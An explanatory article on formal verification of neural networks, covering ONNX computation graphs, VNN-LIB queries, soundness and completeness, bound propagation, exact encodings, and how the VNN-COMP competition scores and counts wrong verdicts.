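# Formal verification of neural networks: soundness guarantees and graph optimisation

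## Networks as graphs, and what a verifier is asked

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated region. A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. The field began with networks that act as controllers, and its oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, models an aircraft controller. The network takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties the network should have.

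A proof of such a property is about a mathematical function, but the advice comes from a program that runs on particular hardware and rounds its arithmetic. Several conversions connect the trained network, the function in the proof and the program. Some of them are graph rewrites, which change the network's list of operations, usually to make the network faster or easier to analyse, and should leave its function unchanged. Whether a proof still holds after these conversions depends on the details of each, starting with how the network is written down.

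### The computation graph

A computation graph represents a network as nodes, which are operations, connected by the tensors that pass between them. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a vector, a matrix, or the stack of three matrices that holds a colour image. In a feed-forward network no node depends on its own result, so a computer can calculate the output by evaluating each node once, in order. Four kinds of node are enough to build many image classifiers.

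An affine layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, giving $y = Wx + b$. ONNX's *Gemm* operator, short for general matrix multiplication, computes $Y = \alpha A'B' + \beta C$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have their default value of 1, this is an affine layer in which $A'$ is the input, $B'$ is the weights and $C$ is the added vector.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. This too is an affine map. Its matrix would be huge and mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated in every row.

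Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel of a tensor (a colour image starts with three channels, one per colour). During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples. Once training is over they are constants, and ONNX's *BatchNormalization* operator then computes

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}\, s + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the fixed mean and variance, $s$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $c$ is a small constant (0.00001 by default) that prevents division by zero. Put $a = s/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}$ and the formula becomes $y = ax + (b - a\mu)$, which is again affine.

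ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces each number $x$ by $\max(0, x)$ and is the only one of the four that is not affine. A chain of affine maps is itself affine, so without ReLU a deep network could compute only what a single affine layer can. ReLU also makes verification hard, because each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, and a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, each with its own affine function.

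Most verifiers read these graphs from files in ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format. The ONNX documentation gives the example of a linear regression with two nodes. A MatMul node takes the input `x` and the coefficients `a` and produces an intermediate tensor `r`, and an Add node takes `r` and a constant `c` and produces the output `y`. The coefficients never change, so the file can store them as constants, which ONNX calls initializers. Matching names define the graph's edges, so a node that lists `r` among its inputs reads from the node that lists `r` among its outputs. The ONNX specification therefore requires every output name to be unique. It also forbids cycles and requires the file to list each node after the nodes it depends on. It treats a model without random-number operators as a stateless function, which should return the same output for the same input.

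Each file also has an opset number, which gives the version of the operator definitions it uses. ONNX revised the Add operator in opsets 6, 7, 13 and 14, so a file with opset 15 uses the version 14 definition of Add, and a file with opset 12 uses version 7. Up to version 13, Gemm accepted only matrices as its first input, while version 29 also accepts vectors and higher-dimensional tensors. Determining what a file computes therefore requires the opset number as well as the list of nodes, and even then some operator definitions are informal.

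### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a condition on inputs together with a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. Write $f$ for the network, $P$ for the input condition and $Q$ for the output condition, and the property is

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

The inputs that satisfy $P$ make up the input region $X$, which is very often a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output violates $Q$.

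The simplest output condition is a threshold, which requires a chosen output to stay below (or above) a fixed number for every input in the box. The third ACAS Xu property is slightly more complicated. It requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier takes this as five ranges of input values and a constraint on the outputs.

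Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. Take a picture $x^*$ that the network classifies as a cat, and require the answer "cat" for every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. A classifier has one output per class and its answer is the class with the largest output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the region as all $x$ with $\|x - x^*\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $p$ selects the way of measuring distance. With the maximum norm, for instance, each pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$ and the region is a box. They then attach one more affine layer to the network, which subtracts the output of each class from the output of the class $y^*$ that the network gives to $x^*$. Robustness now amounts to

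$$f(x)_{y^*} - f(x)_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every class } i,$$

which is a threshold property of a slightly larger graph.

Cordeiro and colleagues instead define a network as robust at $x^*$ if inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x^*$ give outputs within $\delta$ of $f(x^*)$. A network can meet one definition and fail the other. If two classes are nearly tied at $x^*$, a very small change in the outputs can change the predicted class, but if one class is far ahead, the outputs can change a lot without affecting the prediction. To interpret a claim that a network "is robust", readers need to know which definition the verifier used.

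A very small network is enough to try these notions out:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

with the property that $y$ is at most 1.5. As a graph it has an affine layer that turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, a ReLU node, and a second affine layer that adds the two results. Whatever the sign of $x$, one of the two terms is zero and the other is the absolute value of $x$. So $y = |x|$, which never exceeds 1 on this interval, and the property is true with 0.5 to spare. A person sees this at a glance. A verifier has to recover it from the nodes, and neither ReLU term, taken alone, carries the information that the other one must be zero.

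### The query describes a counterexample

Verifiers take properties in a common language, VNN-LIB, and a VNN-LIB query describes what would refute the property. For the absolute-value network, in version 2.0 of the language and without the line that gives the version, it looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
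(assert (>  Y[0] 1.5))
```

The first two assertions define the input region, and the third negates the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. An input that satisfies the query is a counterexample, and the verdict is "violated". If the verifier proves the query unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the verdict is "holds". If it reaches neither conclusion, often because it ran out of time, it returns "unknown". A verifier is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property is true, and complete if, given enough time, it answers "holds" whenever the property is true.

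The convention is easy to get wrong, because whoever writes the query has to negate the property by hand. Robustness requires the right class to beat every other class, so its negation is an "or" stating that at least one other class wins. A mistake in the input bounds can be worse than one in the output condition. If someone swaps the two limits above and asks for an $x$ that is at least 1 and at most −1, the query is unsatisfiable and the verdict is "holds" for any network. Such mistakes are hard to spot in long queries. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness query for one image that takes up a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical statement fits on one.

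The network is stored in an ONNX file separate from the query. Roy and colleagues defend this separation by arguing that it lets a verifier work directly on the model file used in deployment, rather than on a copy re-encoded inside the query. The query also doesn't name a particular model file, so its author doesn't have to rewrite it after a re-export, and the same text can apply to many different functions depending on the file supplied with it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025. This version at least makes the type of number explicit, which version 1.0 could not do. The word `real` in the query above lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the network will run in rounded arithmetic.

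The annual competition of the field, VNN-COMP, uses both formats. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, an incorrect one cost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. Since nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation. They ran its counterexample through onnxruntime, a widely used program for executing ONNX files, and accepted the claim if the output broke the property. Some tools had reported outputs that differed from those of onnxruntime, and the organisers discarded the reported values. A "holds" went through no such check. It counted as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. (A seventh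 edition followed on the calendar for July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.)

### Why testing does not settle the matter

One counterexample refutes a property, but no number of passed tests can prove it, because each test tries one point and an interval contains infinitely many. Suppose a network with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, violates its property only inside a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1. That cube fills one hundred-thousandth of the input region, so a hundred random tests have about one chance in a thousand of hitting it. A search that follows the slope of the outputs will do better than chance, but its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove the property either.

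Testing is still a quick way to start. NNV is a verifier from Vanderbilt University, and according to its *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, its competition script first tries 100 random inputs. If none is a counterexample, the script moves to reachability analysis, which computes the set of all outputs the network can produce from the input region, or a larger set that contains it.

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so one could in principle test a network on every input. This is practical for the absolute-value network, because single precision, the usual 32-bit format for neural networks, has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, and an ordinary computer can try them all. But five inputs between 0 and 1 already have about $10^{45}$ combinations, and an image has hundreds of inputs or more. Even a complete test would cover only one machine's way of doing the arithmetic.

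### Rounding

A floating-point number is a signed significand multiplied by a power of two, and the format limits the number of digits in the significand. Single precision stores 23 bits of the significand and double precision stores 52. Ordinary numbers have one extra bit of precision because their leading bit is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored. Single precision can therefore represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that.

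Szász and colleagues give the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ as an example. In single precision, the first addition should give 16,777,217, but the format can't represent that number. It lies halfway between two numbers the format can represent, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216, so the subtraction gives 0. In double precision, every step is exact and the answer is 1. If the order is changed to $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, single precision also gives 1. Floating-point addition therefore depends on order, unlike addition of real numbers. Double precision has the same problem with sums that involve $2^{53}$.

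Each output of an affine layer is a sum of products, often hundreds of them, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that an ONNX file does not specify the order of addition. On parallel hardware, the order can even change from one run to the next. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but a property is a sharp inequality, so an output of −0.000000001 violates a condition that the output be at least 0. Few networks of practical size avoid rounding errors entirely. The absolute-value network does, because changing a sign, applying ReLU and adding zero are all exact, so the program and the real-number function agree on every input that the number format can represent.

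### From the trained model to the running program

Verification usually begins with a model trained in a framework such as PyTorch, which an exporter converts to an ONNX file. Cordeiro and colleagues write $f$ for the trained network and $f^*$ for the exported one, and describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. A tool may then rewrite the exported graph to make verification easier, for instance by folding a batch normalisation into the affine layer before it. This step is algebraically exact, but the tool usually has to round the new weights to store them. The verifier often interprets the resulting graph as a function on real numbers, but does its own calculations in floating point.

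The running program may not come from the rewritten graph. A runtime such as onnxruntime may load the exported file and optimise it separately, for example by fusing layers or choosing between several algorithms for the same convolution. The ONNX specification permits this because it prescribes no method of execution and lets an implementation represent the model differently in memory while optimising it. The proof and the running program are then derived separately from the exported file. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications assume that a guarantee about $f^*$ extends to $f$. A "holds" result could be about at least four things: the trained model, the exported file, the rewritten graph or the running program.

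## What soundness means and how verifiers achieve it

Wherever its input file came from, a verifier ends up analysing one particular function. Call that function $f$ and treat it, for now, as a function on real numbers. Write $V(f, P, Q)$ for the verdict of a verifier $V$ on $f$ with input condition $P$ and output condition $Q$. In symbols, soundness means that

$$V(f, P, Q) = \text{holds} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the property is true},$$

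and completeness means that, given enough time,

$$\text{the property is true} \;\Rightarrow\; V(f, P, Q) = \text{holds}.$$

Soundness and completeness are converse implications, so a verifier can satisfy one without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never wrongly returns "holds", and one that always returns "holds" is complete, but both are useless.

A less trivial example is a program that searches hard for a counterexample and answers "holds" if it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that such a program is complete, since a true property has no counterexample to find, but not sound. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, works roughly this way. It runs the network on well-spread sample points, searches near the most promising points for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "holds" if the range it finds satisfies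 the property. The true range may be wider, and the tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

Neither definition covers a wrong "violated" verdict, so a verifier that reports false violations can still be sound. Some people use "complete" more strictly. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a description of the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always returns true or false. This stricter meaning excludes a tool that proves every true property but runs forever on some false ones.

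A complete verifier becomes incomplete under a time limit. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes a note from the developers of the verifier NeVer2 that a stopping rule such as a timeout has this effect on their algorithm. A time limit does not relax the soundness requirement, so a tool that runs out of time must answer "unknown".

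### What a sound "holds" leaves open

A sound verifier can prove that a classifier is robust even if the classifier is inaccurate. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and certified accuracy for six networks. One of them, trained on small photographs in ten classes, classifies 57.19% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 35.49% when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255 of its range.

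The property may also fail to express what its author intended. The safeNLP benchmark contains small networks that classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Each network's input is a vector of 30 numbers, computed from the sentence with the help of another model. To express the requirement that rephrasing a question shouldn't change the network's answer, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of generated rewordings. A "holds" result covers every point in that box, including points that match no sentence. But the proof doesn't apply to rewordings outside the box, which may include some that nobody generated.

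Probabilistic guarantees are weaker in a different way. The verifier NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that only requires running the network. It uses some random inputs to propose a set of outputs and others to adjust the set's size, so that the output for a further random input lies in the set with at least a chosen probability. This scales to networks that are too large for NNV's other methods. But a 99.9% guarantee can be correct for the earlier five-input network, whose violations fill one hundred-thousandth of the input region, even though the property is false. The guarantee also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the samples, so it doesn't apply if an attacker chooses them. A "holds" answer based on such a guarantee therefore isn't sound in the sense used here.

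### Bounds for every node

Bound propagation achieves soundness by computing, for each node $v$ in the graph, a set $B_v$ that contains every value the node can take when the network's input lies in the input region $X$, and possibly other values. The verifier goes through the nodes in order, starting by assigning $X$ to the input node. At every other node $v$, the set must meet one local condition: if each value entering $v$ lies in its own set, then the result of $v$ lies in $B_v$.

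The local condition is enough to bound the whole network. For any input $x$ in $X$, the value at the input node lies in that node's set. If the values at all the nodes before $v$ lie in their sets, then by the local condition the value at $v$ lies in $B_v$. By induction, the value at every node, including the output, lies in that node's set. If every point of the output's set satisfies $Q$, the property is true. If some points don't, the result is inconclusive because the network may never produce them, and the verifier has to return "unknown" or use a more precise method.

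The simplest sets are intervals. For an affine node $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with each $x_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the upper bound is

$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i,$$

and the lower bound is the same expression with $l_i$ and $u_i$ exchanged. ReLU never decreases, so it turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. A program that can't represent a bound exactly rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which keeps the interval large enough.

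If the rule for one operator gives a set that is even slightly too small, the induction fails for every node that depends on it, and soundness is lost. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, looks for such faults by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values lie within the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but finding none doesn't prove that the bounds are sound.

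Now take the absolute-value network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, with the property that $y$ is at most 1.5. The first layer computes $x$ and $-x$, which both get the interval $[-1, 1]$. After ReLU, both intervals are $[0, 1]$. Their sum is $[0, 2]$, which contains values above 1.5, so the verdict is "unknown", even though the true range is $[0, 1]$. The intervals are correct at every node, but they allow both ReLU outputs to be 1 at once, which no $x$ produces.

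### Linear bounds

Constant bounds lose the information that both terms depend on the same $x$. Linear bound propagation keeps it by bounding each node with linear functions of earlier nodes.

For an affine layer this is exact. For a ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ there are three cases. If $l \ge 0$, the output is $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is 0. In both cases the ReLU is called stable, and it needs no approximation. If $l < 0 < u$, the graph of ReLU has a bend inside the interval, and the verifier draws a straight line from the point $(l, 0)$ to the point $(u, u)$. ReLU is convex, so it lies on or below this line:

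$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both ReLUs, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le (-x+1)/2$. Adding the two,

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1 on $y$. This is below 1.5, so the verdict is "holds", with a margin of 0.5. No tighter bound exists, because $y$ reaches 1 at both ends of the interval.

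A network with negative weights also needs lower lines, because a larger value at a node then means a smaller output. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works, because it never rises above ReLU. The slope $\alpha$ affects how tight the final bound is, and the best slope at one node depends on the slopes at the others. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. An inexact search doesn't put the proof at risk, because a poor slope loosens the bound but never makes it wrong.

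In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer, so linear bounds can be as inconclusive as the intervals were on the small example.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds for a region are too loose to prove the property, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the region into parts and bounds each part separately. If the parts together cover the region and the property holds on each of them, it holds on the whole region. Branch and bound is therefore sound if the bounding method is sound and the verifier checks every part.

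If the verifier cuts the example at $x = 0$, plain intervals are enough. On $[0, 1]$ the first ReLU outputs something in $[0, 1]$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ is at most 1. On $[-1, 0]$ the two ReLUs swap roles and the bound is the same. A worse cut only makes the proof take longer. If the verifier cuts at 0.6, the left part $[-1, 0.6]$ gets the upper bound $0.6 + 1 = 1.6$, which is still too high. Cutting that part again at $-0.2$ gives upper bounds of 1 and 0.8, which completes the proof.

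Splitting the input region works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. It is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of $n$ pixel values once produces $2^n$ boxes. For images, verifiers usually branch on a ReLU instead, treating the case where its input is at least 0 separately from the case where it is at most 0, because the ReLU is linear in each case.

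The bounding method must also use the new assumption elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the verifier branches on the first ReLU of the example and considers the case $x \ge 0$, but records only that the first ReLU now outputs its own input. The second ReLU still has the input interval $[-1, 1]$, so plain intervals again give $y \le 2$. The interval bound improves only when the verifier also applies the assumption to the other path through the graph. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including constraints from branching in linear bounds.

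Branching on ReLUs makes the method complete for ReLU networks with linear properties. After at most as many steps as there are ReLUs, every ReLU on a branch has a fixed sign, so the network is affine there. The remaining problem is a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved exactly. The procedure ends because there are finitely many branches.

Splitting only the input region doesn't give the same assurance. Suppose a graph computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at two separate nodes and subtracts one from the other, with $x$ in $[0, 1]$, and the property is that the result is at most 0. The property is true because the result is always exactly 0. But the interval upper bound on any piece $[a, b]$ is $b - a$, which is positive however small the piece, so the verifier can keep splitting forever. It would finish if the property allowed results up to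 any fixed number above 0.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry from RWTH Aachen University, uses the gradient of the outputs to search for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds, and stops without branching if they fail. On the 3,373 instances of the main track, it found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties. α,β-CROWN, which does branch, found 17% more violations (1,182) and proved more than three times as many properties (1,982). Branching can't explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and had results on 17 benchmarks instead of 24.

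### Exact encodings

A verifier can also translate the whole question into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. One such form is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. For a ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$, where $l < 0 < u$, and output $a$, the encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1 and requires

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\delta, \qquad a \le z - l(1 - \delta).$$

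These constraints force $a = z$ and $z \ge 0$ when $\delta = 1$, and $a = 0$ and $z \le 0$ when $\delta = 0$, so they describe ReLU exactly. The example has two such variables, which gives four combinations. When the two variables differ, $y$ can be at most 1, and when they are equal, $x$ and therefore $y$ must be 0. The largest possible $y$ is 1, so the property holds.

If the solver lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints together limit $a$ to at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, which is the upper line from linear bound propagation. Mixed-integer solvers use this kind of relaxation to discard combinations without trying them, so in practice the method closely resembles branch and bound.

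The encoding needs finite, correct bounds $l$ and $u$. If $z$ can reach 2 but the encoding has $u = 1$, it excludes every input with $z$ above 1, possibly including a counterexample. Verifiers often compute $l$ and $u beforehand by sound bound propagation, which also shows which ReLUs are stable and need no integer variable.

A verifier can also use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). It writes each ReLU as a logical statement, "either $z \ge 0$ and $a = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $a = 0$", and adds the assertions of the query. An SMT solver then chooses one side of each "or" and checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold. In the example, the query asserts that $y > 1.5$. If $x \ge 0$, the second ReLU must output 0, so $y = x \le 1$, which contradicts the query. The case $x \le 0$ fails in the same way, so the query is unsatisfiable and the verdict is "holds".

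NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, follows this design. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that excludes the combination responsible, so that the search doesn't reach the same contradiction again.

Both encodings are complete only if they represent every operator exactly, which is possible for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf contains sigmoids and sines, which have no such exact encoding. The solver must also be correct, and Szász and colleagues warn that heuristics inside such solvers can break soundness.

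### What completeness costs

Szász and colleagues also cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which starts from random 3-SAT formulas, illustrates why this is hard. Such a formula has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. No known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas.

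The benchmark turns a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses into a network with $v$ inputs, $c + 2v$ ReLUs and two outputs. A construction of this size works as follows. For the clause above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as each input is exactly 0 or 1. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the second output adds up

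$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

over all inputs. Each term is positive for any $x_i$ strictly between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is then a solution of the formula. A verifier that quickly decided every such query would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This describes the worst case, and practical networks vary widely in how hard they are to verify. The ACAS Xu instances originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. But on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of these networks, it left 14.33% undecided.

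The difficulty of verification also depends on how the graph represents the function. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, turns a network into an equivalent one with fewer stable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. The identity $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ shows how this is possible, since it replaces $t$ with two ReLUs that may both need case distinctions. A sound verifier stays sound on the new graph but may run out of time.

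### Checking a verdict

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on the reported input and seeing whether the output violates the property, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it found the input.

Nobody can check a "holds" verdict this way, because it is a claim about every input in the region. The evidence for it is the verifier's whole computation, with all its bounds and branches. Every false property of a ReLU network has a short refutation, but some true properties have no short proof unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. A verifier can write out its reasoning as a certificate for a separate program to check, but VNN-COMP doesn't yet require one.

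The competition's scoring reflects this difference, since the organisers can replay a counterexample but not a proof. In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Brix and colleagues report the same values for 2024, and Ladner and colleagues report them for 2026.

A penalty of 150 sounds prohibitive, but it applies to a wrong "holds" only if a rival finds a valid counterexample. Say a tool's "holds" is wrong with probability $p$, and a rival exposes a wrong one with probability $q$. The expected score is

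$$10(1 - pq) - 150pq = 10 - 160pq,$$

which is positive whenever $pq$ is below 1/16. A tool that is wrong one time in ten still gains from answering as long as rivals catch fewer than about 62% of its errors. The loss also has a floor, because the organisers turn a negative total on a benchmark into a score of 0 for that benchmark. SobolBox met this floor in 2026 on a benchmark of image-generating networks, where 19 correct answers and two wrong ones added up to −110 points.

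### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

The organisers publish a count of incorrect results for each tool on the main track. For 2025 they published two, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when they replayed it, then rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
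|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | – | – | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | – | – | 1 |
| NNV | – | 19 | – |
| PyRAT | – | 2 | – |

(A dash means that the organisers list no incorrect results for the tool.)

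The organisers label these counts "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. They include cases in which a tool claimed a violation but failed to back it up, so they are not counts of unsound proofs. Most of Agate's 955 seem to be such cases. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples made them invalid. On ACAS Xu, where other tools found 47 violations, Agate had 46 penalties and no accepted violations.

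Between the two 2025 columns, the number of accepted violations did not change for any tool. The number of accepted "holds" answers fell by 382 for SobolBox, 19 for NNV, 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT, and each tool's incorrect results rose by the same amount. So every additional error was a "holds" answer contradicted by a newly accepted counterexample. Those answers may still be correct, because a counterexample that needs the tolerance may violate only a slightly stricter property, while the original property is true. The change made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

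For 2026 the organisers distinguished exact violations from violations within a tolerance. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the query exactly, and the organisers compute its output with fixed software versions. If that output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against every tool that answered "holds". If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the others lose nothing. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They say it makes borderline results reproducible but concede that these results still depend on the software that runs the network.

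The 2026 column is hard to compare with the others because the rules and benchmarks were different. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT's rise from 5 to 94 came from the benchmarks and the checks, not from a change to the tool.

A larger limitation is that the scheme can't detect a wrong "holds" when no tool finds a counterexample, which can happen because counterexamples are rare or because the tools share a mistake. Many of the tools use similar searches and similar bounds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, illustrates the limitation. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. It proved 1,947 properties on the main track and does not appear in the list of incorrect results, but for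 those proofs this means only that no rival tool produced a valid counterexample.

Some benchmarks can hardly expose an unsound tool. The vision transformer benchmark excludes instances for which a strong search found a counterexample, so the remaining instances may not reveal soundness problems, a limitation acknowledged in its description. A program that always answered "holds" would do very well on it. For this reason, the CIFAR-100 benchmark of image classifiers keeps about 18% of instances with known counterexamples.

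Benchmarks with answers known in advance are a better test of soundness. The right verdict is known for each of the 100 formulas in SAT ReLU, half of which have a solution. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In the 2025 version, every instance had one, so any "holds" verdict probably meant a bug. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list using known answers as ground truth among the ideas for future competitions, and name proofs of "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

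## Errors inside the verifier and proofs that can be checked

The induction that proves bound propagation sound is about the algorithm, but a verifier is a large program that implements it. A programming error, or a calculation that rounds a number in the wrong direction, can make the verifier report that a property holds when it does not.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a typical programming error in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for several verifiers. The error concerned average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each small window of pixels with its average. The code assumed that the window's size equalled its stride, the distance the window moves between averages. When the two differed, the library returned unsound bounds without an error message.

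Rounding can make a verifier unsound even when its formulas are correct. Suppose a network computes $(2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$ for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, which equals $x$ in real arithmetic. A verifier that uses single precision with ordinary rounding would round the sum's upper bound from $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$, then subtract $2^{24}$ to get an upper bound of 0 for the output. It would "prove" that the output never exceeds 0.5, although the output reaches 1 when $x = 1$. Rounding the upper bound upwards gives $2^{24} + 2$ for the sum and 2 for the output, which is loose but sound. The description of the verifier PyRAT reproduced by Ladner and colleagues includes a guarantee of this kind of floating-point soundness on a CPU, but not on a GPU, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

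Verifiers that call an external solver also depend on the solver's rounding, which has produced false "holds" verdicts. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) cites *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) among the works that demonstrated this danger.

### Finding errors by comparing verifiers

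When two verifiers disagree, replaying the reported counterexample usually shows which one is wrong. Developers then have to find the cause, which is hard in a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work with delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies a bug-triggering input for as long as the bug persists.

DelBugV takes the faulty verifier, a second verifier as a reference, and a network and property for which the two return different results. Its most effective simplification removes a whole layer of ReLUs. It runs the network on the counterexample, records which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero, and fixes each one in that state. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one. The new network computes a different function, but it gives the same output on the counterexample, apart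 from rounding. A genuine counterexample therefore remains valid, and a verifier that still returns "holds" is still wrong. DelBugV runs both verifiers again, keeps the smaller network if their results still differ, and otherwise tries another simplification, such as merging two neurons in the same layer.

Elsaleh and Katz tried this on 13 disagreements among four verifiers in the 2021 competition. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average. One went from 1,306 neurons to 11, and a convolutional network went from 9,326 to 12. In six of the 13 cases, only an input and an output layer remained, with no ReLU between them, so the two verifiers disagreed about an affine function. Errors in these cases probably have little to do with the hard part of verification.

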